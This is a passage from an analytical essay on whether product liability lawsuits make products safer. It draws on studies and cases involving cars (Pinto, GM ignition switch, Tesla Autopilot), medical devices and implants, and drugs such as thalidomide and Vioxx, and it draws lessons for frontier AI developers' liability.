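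This is about the most favorable evidence for premise 2 in the American literature, and it is still mixed. Manufacturers do seem to respond to low and moderate levels of liability by investing more. But research spending doesn't necessarily go toward safety, since an engine maker can spend the money on a quieter engine as easily as on a safer one. Causation may also run in the other direction, because Viscusi and Moore found that industries with rapid technological change attract more liability. Viscusi calls the evidence suggestive and admits that cause and effect are difficult to separate.

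If the pattern is real, a country's place on the curve matters as much as its rank. The same increase in liability costs might raise research spending in a country with few suits but reduce it in the United States. American awards are unpredictable as well as large, which is another reason to expect worse results at that end of the curve. By 2008 American courts had made 100 punitive awards of at least $100 million each, and Viscusi argues that firms cannot work out in advance which designs will provoke one. A company that cannot tell which precautions would protect it may stay out of the market altogether.

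### Would makers have done it anyway?

Polinsky and Shavell count a safety feature as a benefit of product liability only if the maker would have left it out without the threat of lawsuits. One of their examples is electronic stability control, which keeps cars from skidding. Manufacturers were installing it before any rule required it because buyers wanted it, so the threat of lawsuits added nothing. By contrast, fear of a lawsuit may be the only reason to fit a lawnmower with a shield that stops it from throwing stones, if buyers do not understand what the shield does and regulators have not thought of it. Even then, a court might also miss the shield's value because it lacks the same information.

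Polinsky and Shavell argue that buyers and regulators usually give makers of widely sold products enough reason to keep them safe. Reporters readily cover dangers that affect thousands of people, and sales can then fall sharply. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Audi's sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own, although a government study later found that drivers were at fault. Polinsky and Shavell add that studies of cars and of a childhood vaccine, like those of small planes, found no measurable gain in safety from greater liability. They conclude that the benefit of liability for widely sold products is often small.

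They allow for exceptions where buyers react weakly, for example when the harm is delayed or hidden. They also think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers to the company, such as fishermen who lose their catch to an oil spill. A frontier AI developer has many customers and plenty of press coverage, so its position is similar to that of the makers of Tylenol, except when its model helps someone harm a stranger.

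Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review* with *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They object that Polinsky and Shavell demand hard statistical proof that lawsuits make products safer but accept much looser evidence for markets and regulators. They argue that markets react slowly, as when defective Firestone tires probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. Regulators, they add, are short of money, exposed to politics and dependent on the companies for information.

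They also doubt that anyone can separate the effects of lawsuits, the market and regulation. A lawsuit may uncover documents that lead to a news story, which scares off buyers and prompts an investigation. Without lawsuits, pressure from both the market and the regulator may weaken. They add that even if lawsuits were redundant, the same reasoning could justify scrapping the regulations instead.

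Critics of Polinsky and Shavell argue that small planes are a poor guide to ordinary goods. The features that keep a plane flying also keep its passengers alive, so manufacturers would work hard on them even without tort law. A toaster, by contrast, can work well for years and then start a fire. Polinsky and Shavell had partly conceded this, saying that markets and regulation may matter more for planes, cars and vaccines than for the average widely sold product.

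Goldberg and Zipursky's most important objection is that the studies compare negligence alone with negligence plus strict liability, and none looks at what happens when injured customers cannot sue at all. This is a fair criticism of anyone who wants to abolish product liability. In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reply that they never proposed abolishing it for all widely sold products, and that their conclusion depends on the product.

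The objection is weaker for comparisons between countries, because Germany and Japan also have product liability, and their manufacturers expect to pay less than American ones. The useful evidence for these countries is what happens when liability costs rise or fall from a level above zero, which the aviation studies measured. Goldberg and Zipursky describe those studies as tests of a change in the legal rule, but the manufacturers' actual payments rose as well.

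In their rejoinder, Polinsky and Shavell also point out that Goldberg and Zipursky cite no study showing that product liability reduced accident rates. Goldberg and Zipursky rely instead on 1983 interviews in which George Eads and Peter Reuter asked executives of large firms what shaped their design decisions, and found that product liability had more influence than regulation or reputation. Polinsky and Shavell leave out such surveys because these do not measure accidents.

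The interviews and the accident figures can both be right. Eads and Reuter also found that the signals from the courts often gave designers no clear direction. Without that direction, a firm may well respond to lawsuits by hiring more engineers, holding more reviews and keeping better records, but still not find the change that would have prevented the next injury.

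## Cars under lawsuits and under regulators

Cars are the best product for testing premise 3, that regulators and reputation would not have led makers to spend the same amount on safety. Investigators record crashes in detail, every rich country regulates car design, and carmakers face far more lawsuits in the United States than in Europe or Japan. If those lawsuits add much to what regulators and buyers already demand, cars built for the American market should protect people better than cars built for other markets.

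### What road deaths measure

Road deaths suggest the opposite. Since 2013 they have fallen by 16% in the EU and risen by 25% in the United States, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Briefing on risks to the EU vehicle market and road safety* (2025). The council campaigns for safer roads and was arguing against letting American-market cars into the EU without European tests. Japan's road deaths also fell in the 1970s, even as people there filed far fewer traffic suits.

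The number of road deaths depends on how far people drive, how often they crash and how often a crash kills someone. Crashworthiness, the protection a car gives in a crash, affects only the last of these. If safer cars made crashes 10% less likely to kill someone, but people drove 20% more and crashed as often per mile, a country's road deaths would rise by 8%.

Seat-belt use and vehicle size also affect road deaths. In the early 2010s, 98% of people in front seats wore belts in France and Germany but only 63% to 75% did in Italy, according to figures that Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues (2018) cite in *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles*. A Belgian study cited by ETSC found that when a pickup truck hits a pedestrian or cyclist, the risk of serious injury is 90% higher and the risk of death almost 200% higher. ETSC blames part of the American rise in deaths on the shift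 to SUVs and light trucks.

European regulators seem to have done more to protect pedestrians than lawsuits have, although in theory lawsuits should help pedestrians most because they are strangers to the carmaker. Since the mid-2000s, the EU has required car fronts that reduce injuries to pedestrians. The United States has no such rule, and the threat of lawsuits did not stop carmakers from selling more and more large trucks there.

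### The same crashes in different cars

Flannagan and colleagues compared the cars themselves, using detailed investigations of real crashes in the United States and several European countries. They included only front-seat occupants aged 13 or over in cars from model year 2003 onward. For each market's cars, they fitted a formula that predicts the chance of a serious or fatal injury from the crash's direction and change of speed, the occupant's age and seat belt use, and other circumstances. They then applied both formulas to the same American crashes and to the same European ones, which removes much of the effect of where and how people drive. The table gives the average predicted chance of a serious or fatal injury.

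| Crashes | US-market cars | EU-market cars |
|---|---|---|
| Front and side impacts, American crashes | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Front and side impacts, European crashes | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Rollovers, American crashes | 7.1% | 12.8% |
| Rollovers, European crashes | 6.7% | 10.3% |

EU-market cars did better in front and side impacts and US-market cars did better in rollovers, whichever set of crashes the researchers used. Neither lead is certain. In American front and side impacts, the gap is 1.2 percentage points with a standard deviation of 2.0, so US-market cars could be safer in those crashes. ETSC cites the study as evidence that EU models are 33% safer in front and side crashes but does not mention the rollovers. A carmakers' trade association paid for the study, and its members stood to save money if the EU and the United States accepted each other's tests.

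If lawsuits made cars much safer, US-market cars should do better in more types of crashes than rollovers. Even their advantage in rollovers may have other causes. Flannagan and colleagues suggest checking whether it comes from the larger share of SUVs and pickups in America or from differences in how many cars had electronic stability control.

Like comparisons of American states, a comparison of the United States and Europe could miss an effect of lawsuits, because carmakers sell similar designs in both places. Babcock (1994), in *Approaches to Product Liability Risk in the U.S. Automotive Industry*, quotes a Saab official who said the company tried to offer the same level of safety wherever it sold cars. Babcock, a lawyer at General Motors, argues that European makers' safety innovations show that carmakers do not need American-style lawsuits to innovate. But Saab, Volvo and Mercedes also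 sold cars in the United States, where injured customers could sue them, so American lawsuits may have influenced their designs.

Flannagan and colleagues presume that the differences come mostly from regulation, but they name crash-test ratings as another possible cause. The American regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), crashes new models and publishes the results, as Euro NCAP does in Europe. Ratings reward makers that exceed the regulatory minimum, and they give buyers the kind of information that the diners in Shavell's restaurant example lack. Polinsky and Shavell cite evidence that Volvo can charge one of the highest premiums in the market, apparently in part because its cars do well in crash tests.

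A rating has an advantage over a verdict because engineers know the test before they start designing. But ratings work only for dangers that a laboratory can reproduce and that buyers care about.

### What moved American carmakers

The history of particular design changes is another way to separate the effects of lawsuits, regulators and reputation. *The Liability Maze*, a 1991 collection edited by Peter Huber and Robert Litan, includes a chapter on cars by John Graham of Harvard. According to Polinsky and Shavell, Graham found no detectable effect of liability on American road deaths from 1950 to 1988. He did find that federal regulation was a main cause of the fall in deaths. Another study, using data from 1975 to 1978, estimated that new federal rules saved as many as 9,200 lives.

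Graham also examined five safety problems closely: the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, Ford transmissions, the roll bar of the Jeep CJ, airbags and seat belts, and all-terrain vehicles. Manufacturers responded mainly because they feared for their reputations and regulators pressured them. Graham concluded that liability was never necessary for a safety improvement, meaning that other pressures would eventually have produced it. In some cases, though, liability helped to speed up the change or would have been enough to cause it by itself.

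Lawsuits can still matter a good deal when a regulator would eventually order the same repair. If a fault kills 40 people a year and a lawsuit brings the repair forward by two years, the suit saves 80 lives.

Graham thought liability often improved safety most by giving a product bad publicity, according to a book review published by FEE, an American free-market foundation. Garber and Adams (1998), in *Product and Stock Market Responses to Automotive Product Liability Verdicts*, tested whether buyers and investors react to verdicts. They found 93 verdicts against carmakers from 1985 to 1996 and could study sales after 61 of them. They detected no general fall in sales of the model in the following month or so. Share prices also showed no clear reaction within two trading days, whether the carmaker won or lost.

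Garber and Adams suggest that buyers rarely hear about verdicts and that carmakers settle the cases most likely to alarm buyers. Nearly all the awards against American carmakers in their sample were below $30 million, which is small compared with the companies' value. Publicity probably has the effect Graham described only when a case becomes a national story, as the Pinto case did.

Verdicts also give engineers poor guidance. Babcock imagines six lawsuits over the same fuel tank, in which plaintiffs argue that it should have been on the left side, on the right, or on either. Three plaintiffs win and three lose with the same arguments, and the juries do not explain why. Federal safety standards, which then filled almost 400 pages, specified in advance what a car had to do. Babcock had a professional interest in this conclusion, but it fits what executives told Eads and Reuter about unclear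 signals.

An engineer writing in the same volume, the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), thought the threat of lawsuits did influence car design, mostly by discouraging new safety features. But Babcock noted that engineers who condemned the lawsuits usually struggled to name a feature that American cars lacked because of them.

Babcock suggested that the best protection against design suits might be to teach engineers to write accurate reports, since plaintiffs often build their cases on pessimistic predictions in company documents. Such training is a response to lawsuits, as premise 2 requires, but it doesn't change the car's design.

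### The Pinto's fuel tank

The Ford Pinto was a small, cheap car with its fuel tank behind the rear axle, where a collision from behind could rupture it. In 1972 a car hit a stalled Pinto on a California freeway, and the resulting fire killed the driver, Lily Gray, and severely burned Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger. At trial, the jury heard that Ford's crash tests had revealed the danger and that the remedies were cheap. According to the appeal court's 1981 opinion in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, a stronger rear structure, a smoother axle, a better bumper and more crush space would together have cost $15.30 a car and protected the tank in a collision at 34 to 38 mph. In 1978 the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

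Ford prepared a memo for the regulator that valued each life saved at $200,000. The memo covered fuel leaks in rollovers across the whole American industry, but popular accounts often cite it as the reason Ford refused to fit an $11 part. The jury did not see it, according to the law professor Gary Schwartz, who studied the case. Makers have to do this kind of calculation to apply the Hand formula, but the memo's notoriety gave companies a reason not to put one in writing.

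Ford changed new Pintos before the Grimshaw verdict because NHTSA had set a stricter fuel tank standard in 1977. It also modified older Pintos that the standard did not cover. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a jury could have taken the modifications as an admission of guilt, which suggests that fear of lawsuits was not the main motive. But Ford announced the recall of the older cars in June 1978, four months after the verdict, while NHTSA was investigating and the press was covering the fires. The verdict, the investigation or the press coverage could have been the deciding factor.

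### General Motors' ignition switch

The Pinto's danger was public knowledge by the time Ford recalled it, but the faulty General Motors ignition switch, which Galasso and Luo link to 124 deaths, stayed hidden for years. The switch, used in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars, turned so easily that a jolt or a heavy key ring could move it out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. By 2005 GM's engineers had reports of cars stalling, but the company treated this as an inconvenience to customers, not a safety problem. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, so GM staff who later investigated the crashes could not easily see why newer cars did better.

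Regulators and crash-test ratings missed the fault. A standard crash test does not show that a switch can slip before the impact, and NHTSA officials considered a formal investigation of the airbag failures in 2007 and again in 2010 but decided against it. The cause was exposed by a lawsuit from the parents of Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia who died in a Cobalt in 2010. An engineer working for their lawyer compared old and new switches and found that GM had changed the part. GM began its recall in February 2014.

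The GM case is good evidence that lawsuits can add something that regulators and reputation do not. It is much weaker evidence of deterrence, since GM sold the defective cars under the American tort system and still took about a decade to recall them. The threat of a large bill can't influence a design if the people responsible for it don't recognize the danger. GM had quietly settled earlier claims, which paid the families but did not warn other drivers. Of the roughly $2.5 billion that GM paid in penalties and settlements, $900 million went to settle a federal criminal case.

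### Tesla's Autopilot

Driver-assistance software is the part of the car industry's record closest to AI. Tesla's Autopilot can steer and brake, but the driver must stay alert. Galasso and Luo point out that drivers may find it harder to concentrate when they are not actively driving. On April 25, 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and injured him.

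Judge Beth Bloom threw out the defective manufacturing claim before the trial but let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages (Fortune, 2025). The remaining claims concerned design and warnings, as would most claims against an AI developer. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Hanson Bridgett, 2025). It ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, Fortune (2025) reported after the verdict.

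According to the defense law firm WSHB, the jury was able to consider punitive damages because of evidence about how Tesla promoted Autopilot, together with testimony about design and warnings. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that even the name "Autopilot" was misleading.

If $42.6 million is 33% of the harm, the total harm was about $129 million, and Tesla would pay 1.9 times that amount. But jury trials over Tesla crashes are rare because courts dismiss many of the suits and Tesla settles others. If one in five crashes like this led to such a verdict and Tesla paid nothing for the other four, r would be about 0.38.

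Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek reported. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

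Tesla settled another lawsuit over an Autopilot death in September, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). Car owners who say that Tesla misled them about self-driving have had less success. The federal Ninth Circuit broke up their class action, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*, so fewer of them will probably bring claims.

The Benavides verdict's effect on the cars is harder to see. The best-known safety change to Autopilot came before it, in December 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger checks on drivers' attention after an NHTSA investigation. In early 2026 Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing, after the state's motor vehicle department threatened to suspend Tesla's license to sell cars. The verdict may have added to the pressure, but the regulator's threat was the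 more direct cause.

The EU relies more on approval before sale. According to ETSC, Tesla's more advanced Full Self Driving software was legal on American roads in March 2025, with mandatory incident reporting, but not on European roads. No one has clearly traced a design change at a rival carmaker to the Benavides verdict, and rivals have less reason to act on it while an appeal court could still overturn it.

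## Medical devices and the suppliers who stopped selling

Makers of medical devices leave more of a public record of why they change a design than car companies, which rarely leave one. Most devices that carry a real risk need clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they go on sale, so researchers can count a company's launches before, during and after a wave of lawsuits. This makes devices a good test of premise 2, that makers respond to court costs by spending on safety rather than by delaying or withdrawing products.

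### What companies did after patients sued

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. For each company, year and FDA product category, such as pulmonary valves, they recorded whether the company had applied to sell a new device and whether it faced mass litigation. They counted only multidistrict litigation, in which one federal judge handles the early stages of similar suits from around the country. They found 215,483 such cases, which were filed against 16 of the companies and concerned 28 of the 2,089 categories.

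In years without litigation, the companies had a 37% chance of applying to sell at least one new device in a category where patients sued them at some point. During litigation, that chance fell by about 15 percentage points, or roughly 40%. Litigation typically lasted about seven years, so a company would apply in 1.5 of those years instead of 2.6. Rivals that sold the same type of device also cut launches, though by less. The sued companies did not cut launches in their other categories, and launches in the affected category recovered about two years after the litigation ended.

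Launches stayed low for as long as the litigation lasted, whether short or long, so the delay probably wasn't just the time engineers needed to improve a device. Galasso and Luo suspect that companies wait because a plaintiff's lawyer could present a redesign as proof that the original was defective. People in the industry told them the same. If so, lawsuits sometimes delay the safer devices they are supposed to encourage. Delay counts as safety investment only if a company accepts it to reduce harm, and this kind mainly protects the company in court.

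The devices that companies did launch during litigation looked safer than their earlier ones, with roughly 60% fewer reports of problems and roughly 75% fewer reports of injury or death. For devices launched after the litigation ended, reports of injury or death were down by more than 95%.

Better engineering is unlikely to explain a fall that large. Doctors may have used the newer devices less or avoided using them in the sickest patients, and Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients received each device. Lawsuits can also inflate the number of reports for older devices, because a maker that learns of an injury from a lawsuit generally has to report it to the FDA.

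Patent data avoid these problems and show a smaller change. Galasso and Luo searched the titles and abstracts of the companies' 114,000 device patents for words such as "safe", "failure" and "error", and classed 6.6% as safety-related. That share rose by 1.7 percentage points during litigation and fell back afterwards. This is direct evidence for premise 2, since companies moved some research toward safety while patients were suing them, but the shift was modest.

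These results concern companies that patients had already sued, but deterrence should also affect companies that only fear a lawsuit. In Galasso and Luo's simple model of that earlier stage, the reward for developing a new device is the extra profit plus any saving in expected liability. If each injury costs the maker $1 million and the current device injures 3 in every 1,000 patients, a new device that injures 1 in 1,000 lowers expected liability by $2,000 per patient, and one that injures 5 in 1,000 raises it by $2,000. Higher liability therefore favors safer devices and discourages riskier ones, including those that would cure more people.

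When states capped pain and suffering damages in malpractice suits, medical device patenting fell by 15%, with the largest drop in the fields where patients were most likely to sue. Doctors who fear lawsuits seem to want equipment that helps them avoid mistakes, and device makers develop it.

### When approval blocks the lawsuit

Regulators affect how many people sue by choosing which reports to publish. Between 1999 and 2019 the FDA let makers of about 100 types of device file summary reports of problems, and it kept these 5.8 million reports in an unpublished database. Galasso and Luo found that litigation became more likely as public reports accumulated, but that unpublished reports made no difference. Plaintiffs' lawyers search the public database for products to sue over.

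National regulators in the EU collected reports of device failures separately and shared them only privately, according to *Europe has a chance to force medical device makers*, by the investigative journalism network ICIJ. A European patient whose implant failed was therefore less likely to learn that other people's had failed too. This secrecy, rather than the courts, may explain some of the difference in how often patients in Europe and the United States bring claims.

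FDA approval can also block a lawsuit altogether. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. Most others go through a lighter process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery, the Supreme Court held that federal law preempts most state-law claims over devices with premarket approval. The ruling does not cover 510(k) devices, and a year later the Court declined to give brand-name medicines similar protection.

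After *Riegel*, litigation over devices with premarket approval fell relative to litigation over high-risk 510(k) devices. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that approvals then rose in high-risk product categories compared with low-risk ones. This suggests that fear of lawsuits had been keeping some devices off the market. Doctors also changed how they treated patients, which is consistent with more of the liability falling on them. Neither result shows whether patients were better off, since more high-risk devices could mean more injuries or more people treated for serious conditions.

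Galasso and Luo used the hidden reports and *Riegel* to check whether lawsuits, rather than problems with the devices themselves, caused the fall in launches. Both checks also showed a fall, but the estimated drop in the yearly chance of a launch was more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The original estimate of 40% is therefore a better guide to the size of the fall.

### Five cents of plastic

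A company can also respond to lawsuits by refusing to sell. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American producer of artificial jaw joints. Surgeons liked its implants, which the FDA had approved in 1983, but the implants began to break up inside patients and damage the bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990.

Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that each implant contained about five cents' worth of it, and that DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from this use. The company faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or about $61,000 per suit. Makers of silicone had a similar experience after patients blamed breast implants for joint and body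 pain.

In the recovery share formula, r = c·s·a + d, plaintiffs' success rate at trial, s, was zero, and nearly all of DuPont's expected cost was d, its own legal bill. Spending more on safety would hardly have reduced that bill, because the patients' complaint was about Vitek's design and they sued DuPont because it had money. The maker's sum from the first section assumes that the company keeps selling and chooses only how careful to be. When more care doesn't reduce the bill, the company can cut it only by selling less.

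DuPont stopped supplying manufacturers of permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others wanted customers to promise to cover any legal claims and to prove they had the insurance to do so. Suppliers gave up little by leaving, since implants brought in a tiny fraction of their polymer revenue.

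Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those products might themselves have discouraged inventors. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices, and FDA applications for high-risk implants fell by about half. Patenting fell at companies of every size, but less at the six largest, which could more easily offer suppliers guarantees or buy materials abroad. DuPont's own patenting of the affected polymers did not fall.

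The number of implant procedures did not drop noticeably after the scandals, which suggests that patients had not lost interest in implants. Foreign companies, which had better access to foreign suppliers, were much less affected than American ones. The withdrawal of American suppliers therefore probably explains much of the fall. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lack of these devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, though this does not fully count the injuries that some of them might have caused.

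In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects companies that supply raw materials or bulk components for implants, but only if they play no part in designing, testing or making the implant and the material is not defective. Implant patenting returned to its earlier level, relative to other devices, within four or five years. Implant makers had also been looking for new suppliers, so the law may not be the only reason for the recovery. Patenting never rose above its earlier level, which suggests that the inventions missing from the intervening years were never made, rather than delayed.

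Galasso and Luo expect the same thing to happen where a large supplier serves many industries, its customers are small enough to go bankrupt, and harm is hard to predict. They name AI as a likely example. A frontier AI developer fits this description when a startup builds a medical assistant on its model. If the assistant harms patients and the startup fails, the patients' lawyers will look for another company that can pay.

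The developer's response should depend on how far its own care reduces its legal costs. Suppose it earns $2 million a year from medical startups and expects $5 million in legal costs. If nothing it does would change those costs, it will stop serving the startups. If $0.5 million of testing would cut them to $1 million, it will do the testing and stay. DuPont was in the first position, because it sold an inert material and knew little about jaws. A developer is more likely to be in the second, since it can test its model on medical questions and often see how customers use it. That is a reason not to copy the 1998 law for AI, because such a law would protect a supplier that could have prevented the harm.

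### The same hip in two countries

The DePuy Pinnacle hip, made by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, allows an unusually direct comparison between the American and English tort systems because patients sued over it in both countries. The lawsuits concerned a version in which a metal ball moved against a metal lining. Some patients reacted badly to the metal debris and needed another operation.

In the United States, a jury awarded $1 billion against Johnson & Johnson in one trial over its Pinnacle hip implant, according to Fortune's *Johnson & Johnson Just Got Hit With a $1B Verdict* (2016). The company later agreed to pay about $1 billion, or about $175,000 per case, to resolve more than 95% of 6,000 cases, according to Claims Journal's *J&J Said to Pay About $1 Billion to Settle Metal-Hip Suits* (2019).

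In England, 312 patients sued together under the British version of the EU's strict liability rules and lost. After a four-month trial, the judge held that the hip's tendency to shed metal was not in itself a defect, according to the court's summary, *Colin Gee and others -v- Depuy International Limited* (2018). The patients also failed to prove that the hip was materially more likely to fail within ten years than a comparable one. Four of the six patients whose claims the court examined in detail had not had the reaction.

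The outcomes support premise 1, since DePuy's expected cost per injured patient was far higher in America. The English patients had a group procedure and a long trial with many experts, so lack of access to the courts does not explain the difference. But if the English judge was right about the evidence, much of what DePuy paid in America was for harm that should not legally have been attributed to the hip's design, and the payments gave DePuy little guidance on how to build a better hip.

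The payments also came too late to have caused the product's withdrawal. DePuy stopped selling the metal-on-metal Pinnacle in 2013, after the FDA tightened its rules for artificial hips. DePuy had recalled another metal hip, the ASR, in 2010, when a British joint registry, which records each implant and any later replacement, showed that more patients than expected needed a repeat operation. The recall covered 93,000 implants, 37,000 of them in the United States (finanzen.at, 2013). The American settlement over the ASR followed three years later, at $2.5 billion for an estimated 8,000 patients (Seewer and Perrone, 2013, *J&J to pay $2.5B to settle hip replacement lawsuits*).

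A regulator and a registry seem to have prompted the two decisions, which counts against premise 3. The threat of lawsuits may still have made DePuy act faster on the registry's figures, since a company that keeps selling after such a warning risks punitive damages.

For lawsuits to deter a company, it must also be able to pay. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. It went into liquidation in 2010, and its founder later received a prison sentence. Patients sued TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that had certified PIP's quality controls, much as Vitek's patients had sued DuPont. A French court ordered TÜV to pay in 2013. In 2017, the EU's highest court held that certifiers have no general duty to make surprise inspections or test devices, and Germany's highest civil court then rejected a German patient's claim.

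### Devices that reached Europe first

European device makers need a certificate from a body such as TÜV, while the riskiest devices in the United States need the FDA's premarket approval. *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) tested whether this difference affects safety by following 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. Of the 206 that reached both markets, 63% went on sale in Europe first, as reported in Fierce Biotech's *Devices first approved in EU more likely to encounter safety issues*. Regulators or makers later issued a safety alert or recall for 27% of the devices first approved in Europe, compared with 14% of those first approved in the United States.

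The approval rules are a likelier cause of this gap than lawsuits. Two-thirds of the devices were eventually sold in both markets, so their makers had to consider American courts whichever market came first. From 2008, *Riegel* also blocked most lawsuits over devices with premarket approval, so the makers of devices that went through the strictest check before sale faced the least risk from American juries.

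Companies may also have chosen to launch their riskier devices in Europe. Easier approval and patients who seldom sue would both be reasons to do so, and the two motives cannot be separated using the alert rates. American approval is not always strict either. The Pinnacle and ASR hips both reached American patients through the 510(k) process, so *Riegel* did not stop those patients from suing.

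## Medicines and vaccines

A regulator must approve a new medicine, based on evidence from clinical trials, before a company can sell it. Among medical devices, only the riskiest face a check that strict. Medicines are therefore a hard test of premise 3, that regulators and reputation would not have produced the same spending. If approval already makes companies careful, medicines should be no safer in a country where patients often sue than in one where they rarely do.

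### Thalidomide

Many of today's approval rules date from thalidomide, a sedative that the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling in 1957. Doctors also prescribed it for nausea in pregnancy, and it damaged embryos in the early weeks. By common estimates, about 10,000 babies worldwide had missing or shortened limbs or other injuries, roughly 5,000 of them in West Germany. The United States had 17 cases, about a thousandth of the West German rate per head of population.

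Lawsuits did not cause that difference. The American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in 1960 and had already given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called trials. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking for better safety data, and the company was still pressing her when Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961. Whatever threat American courts posed had not deterred the company, though they had not yet adopted strict liability for products, so the case does not test the modern American system. East Germany also refused the drug, although drug companies had little to fear from private lawsuits there.

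Compensation for thalidomide injuries came late. Japanese pharmacies sold the drug until the autumn of 1962. There, 63 families sued between 1963 and 1965, according to FindLaw's *Products Liability Law in Japan*, but did not settle until 1974. Legislators reacted mainly by tightening drug approval, as the US Congress did in 1962. West Germany's 1976 medicines law combined approval with strict liability for drug injuries.

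### Vioxx in four countries

Regulators can approve an unsafe drug because a trial with a few thousand patients can miss a harm that looks like an ordinary illness. Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999. A trial in 2000 found more heart attacks among its users than among users of an older painkiller, but the American label did not include the finding until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide in September 2004, after another of its trials confirmed the danger. *Vioxx ruling gives hope for payouts to British 'victims'* (Marks, 2010) reports that more than 80 million people had taken the drug by then. *A bitter pill* (2008), an article from the British charity Legal Action Group, cites FDA research attributing as many as 27,785 heart attacks or deaths to it.

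In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 27,000 American claims. Most plaintiffs were expected to receive $50,000 to $70,000 after legal fees, according to The Independent's *Merck to pay $4.85bn to settle lawsuits over Vioxx drug*. The settlement equals about $175,000 for each heart attack or death in the FDA estimate. If the average harm was $1 million, the settlement alone gives a recovery share r of about 0.17, which is low for one of the largest drug settlements in American history.

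Patients outside the United States received much less. About 400,000 Britons were using Vioxx when Merck withdrew it. Britain's legal aid agency stopped funding the British claimants' case in 2005, and insurers either refused to cover them against having to pay Merck's legal costs or charged too much. A New Jersey court turned away claims from abroad, and by 2010 the British claimants still had no compensation. In Canada, Merck agreed to pay at most C$36.9 million in total (Merck 2012). That is about C$1 per Canadian, compared with about $16 per American in the US settlement.

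An Australian court awarded Graeme Peterson A$287,912 in 2010 for a heart attack he blamed on the drug Vioxx, but he lost on appeal, and the country's highest court refused to hear the case (BioSpace, *Merck & Co., Inc.'s Australia Win in Vioxx Ruling is Upheld*). The appeal judges held that he had not proved that Vioxx caused his heart attack (Merck, *Full Federal Court Rules in MSD Australia’s Favour in Vioxx® Case*, 2011). The trial judge had found that the drug roughly doubled the risk. If a drug exactly doubles a risk, half of the heart attacks among its users would have happened anyway, so the probability that it caused a particular user's heart attack is 50%, just below the "more likely than not" standard a claimant must meet.

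Larger payments abroad would probably not have changed what Merck did, because it made one decision for the whole world. Lawyers for Vioxx users alleged that Merck valued the drug at $889 million a year in sales if it beat Pfizer's rival Celebrex to market and $278 million if it came second, according to the British law firm Irwin Mitchell. Suppose Merck could gain one year of that $611 million difference by skipping a trial that would have revealed the danger, and that all sales were profit. Skipping the trial would have been financially worthwhile if Merck put the chance of a $4.85 billion bill below 12.6%. Paying British claimants at the American rate per head would have added about $1 billion to the bill and lowered that threshold to 10.4%. British law would therefore have changed the decision only if Merck's estimate lay between the two thresholds.

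### Suing over an approved drug

The Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Wyeth v. Levine* allows American patients to sue over approved drugs, though a year earlier the Court had shielded makers of the riskiest medical devices from such suits. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost part of an arm to gangrene after a clinic injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan in a way that let it reach an artery. She argued that the label should have ruled out that method, and Wyeth replied that the FDA had approved the label. The Court sided with Levine because FDA rules allow the maker of a brand-name drug to strengthen a warning before getting approval. Federal law preempts such a claim only on clear evidence that the FDA would have refused the stronger warning. In 2019 the Court added that the maker must have fully informed the FDA about the risk.

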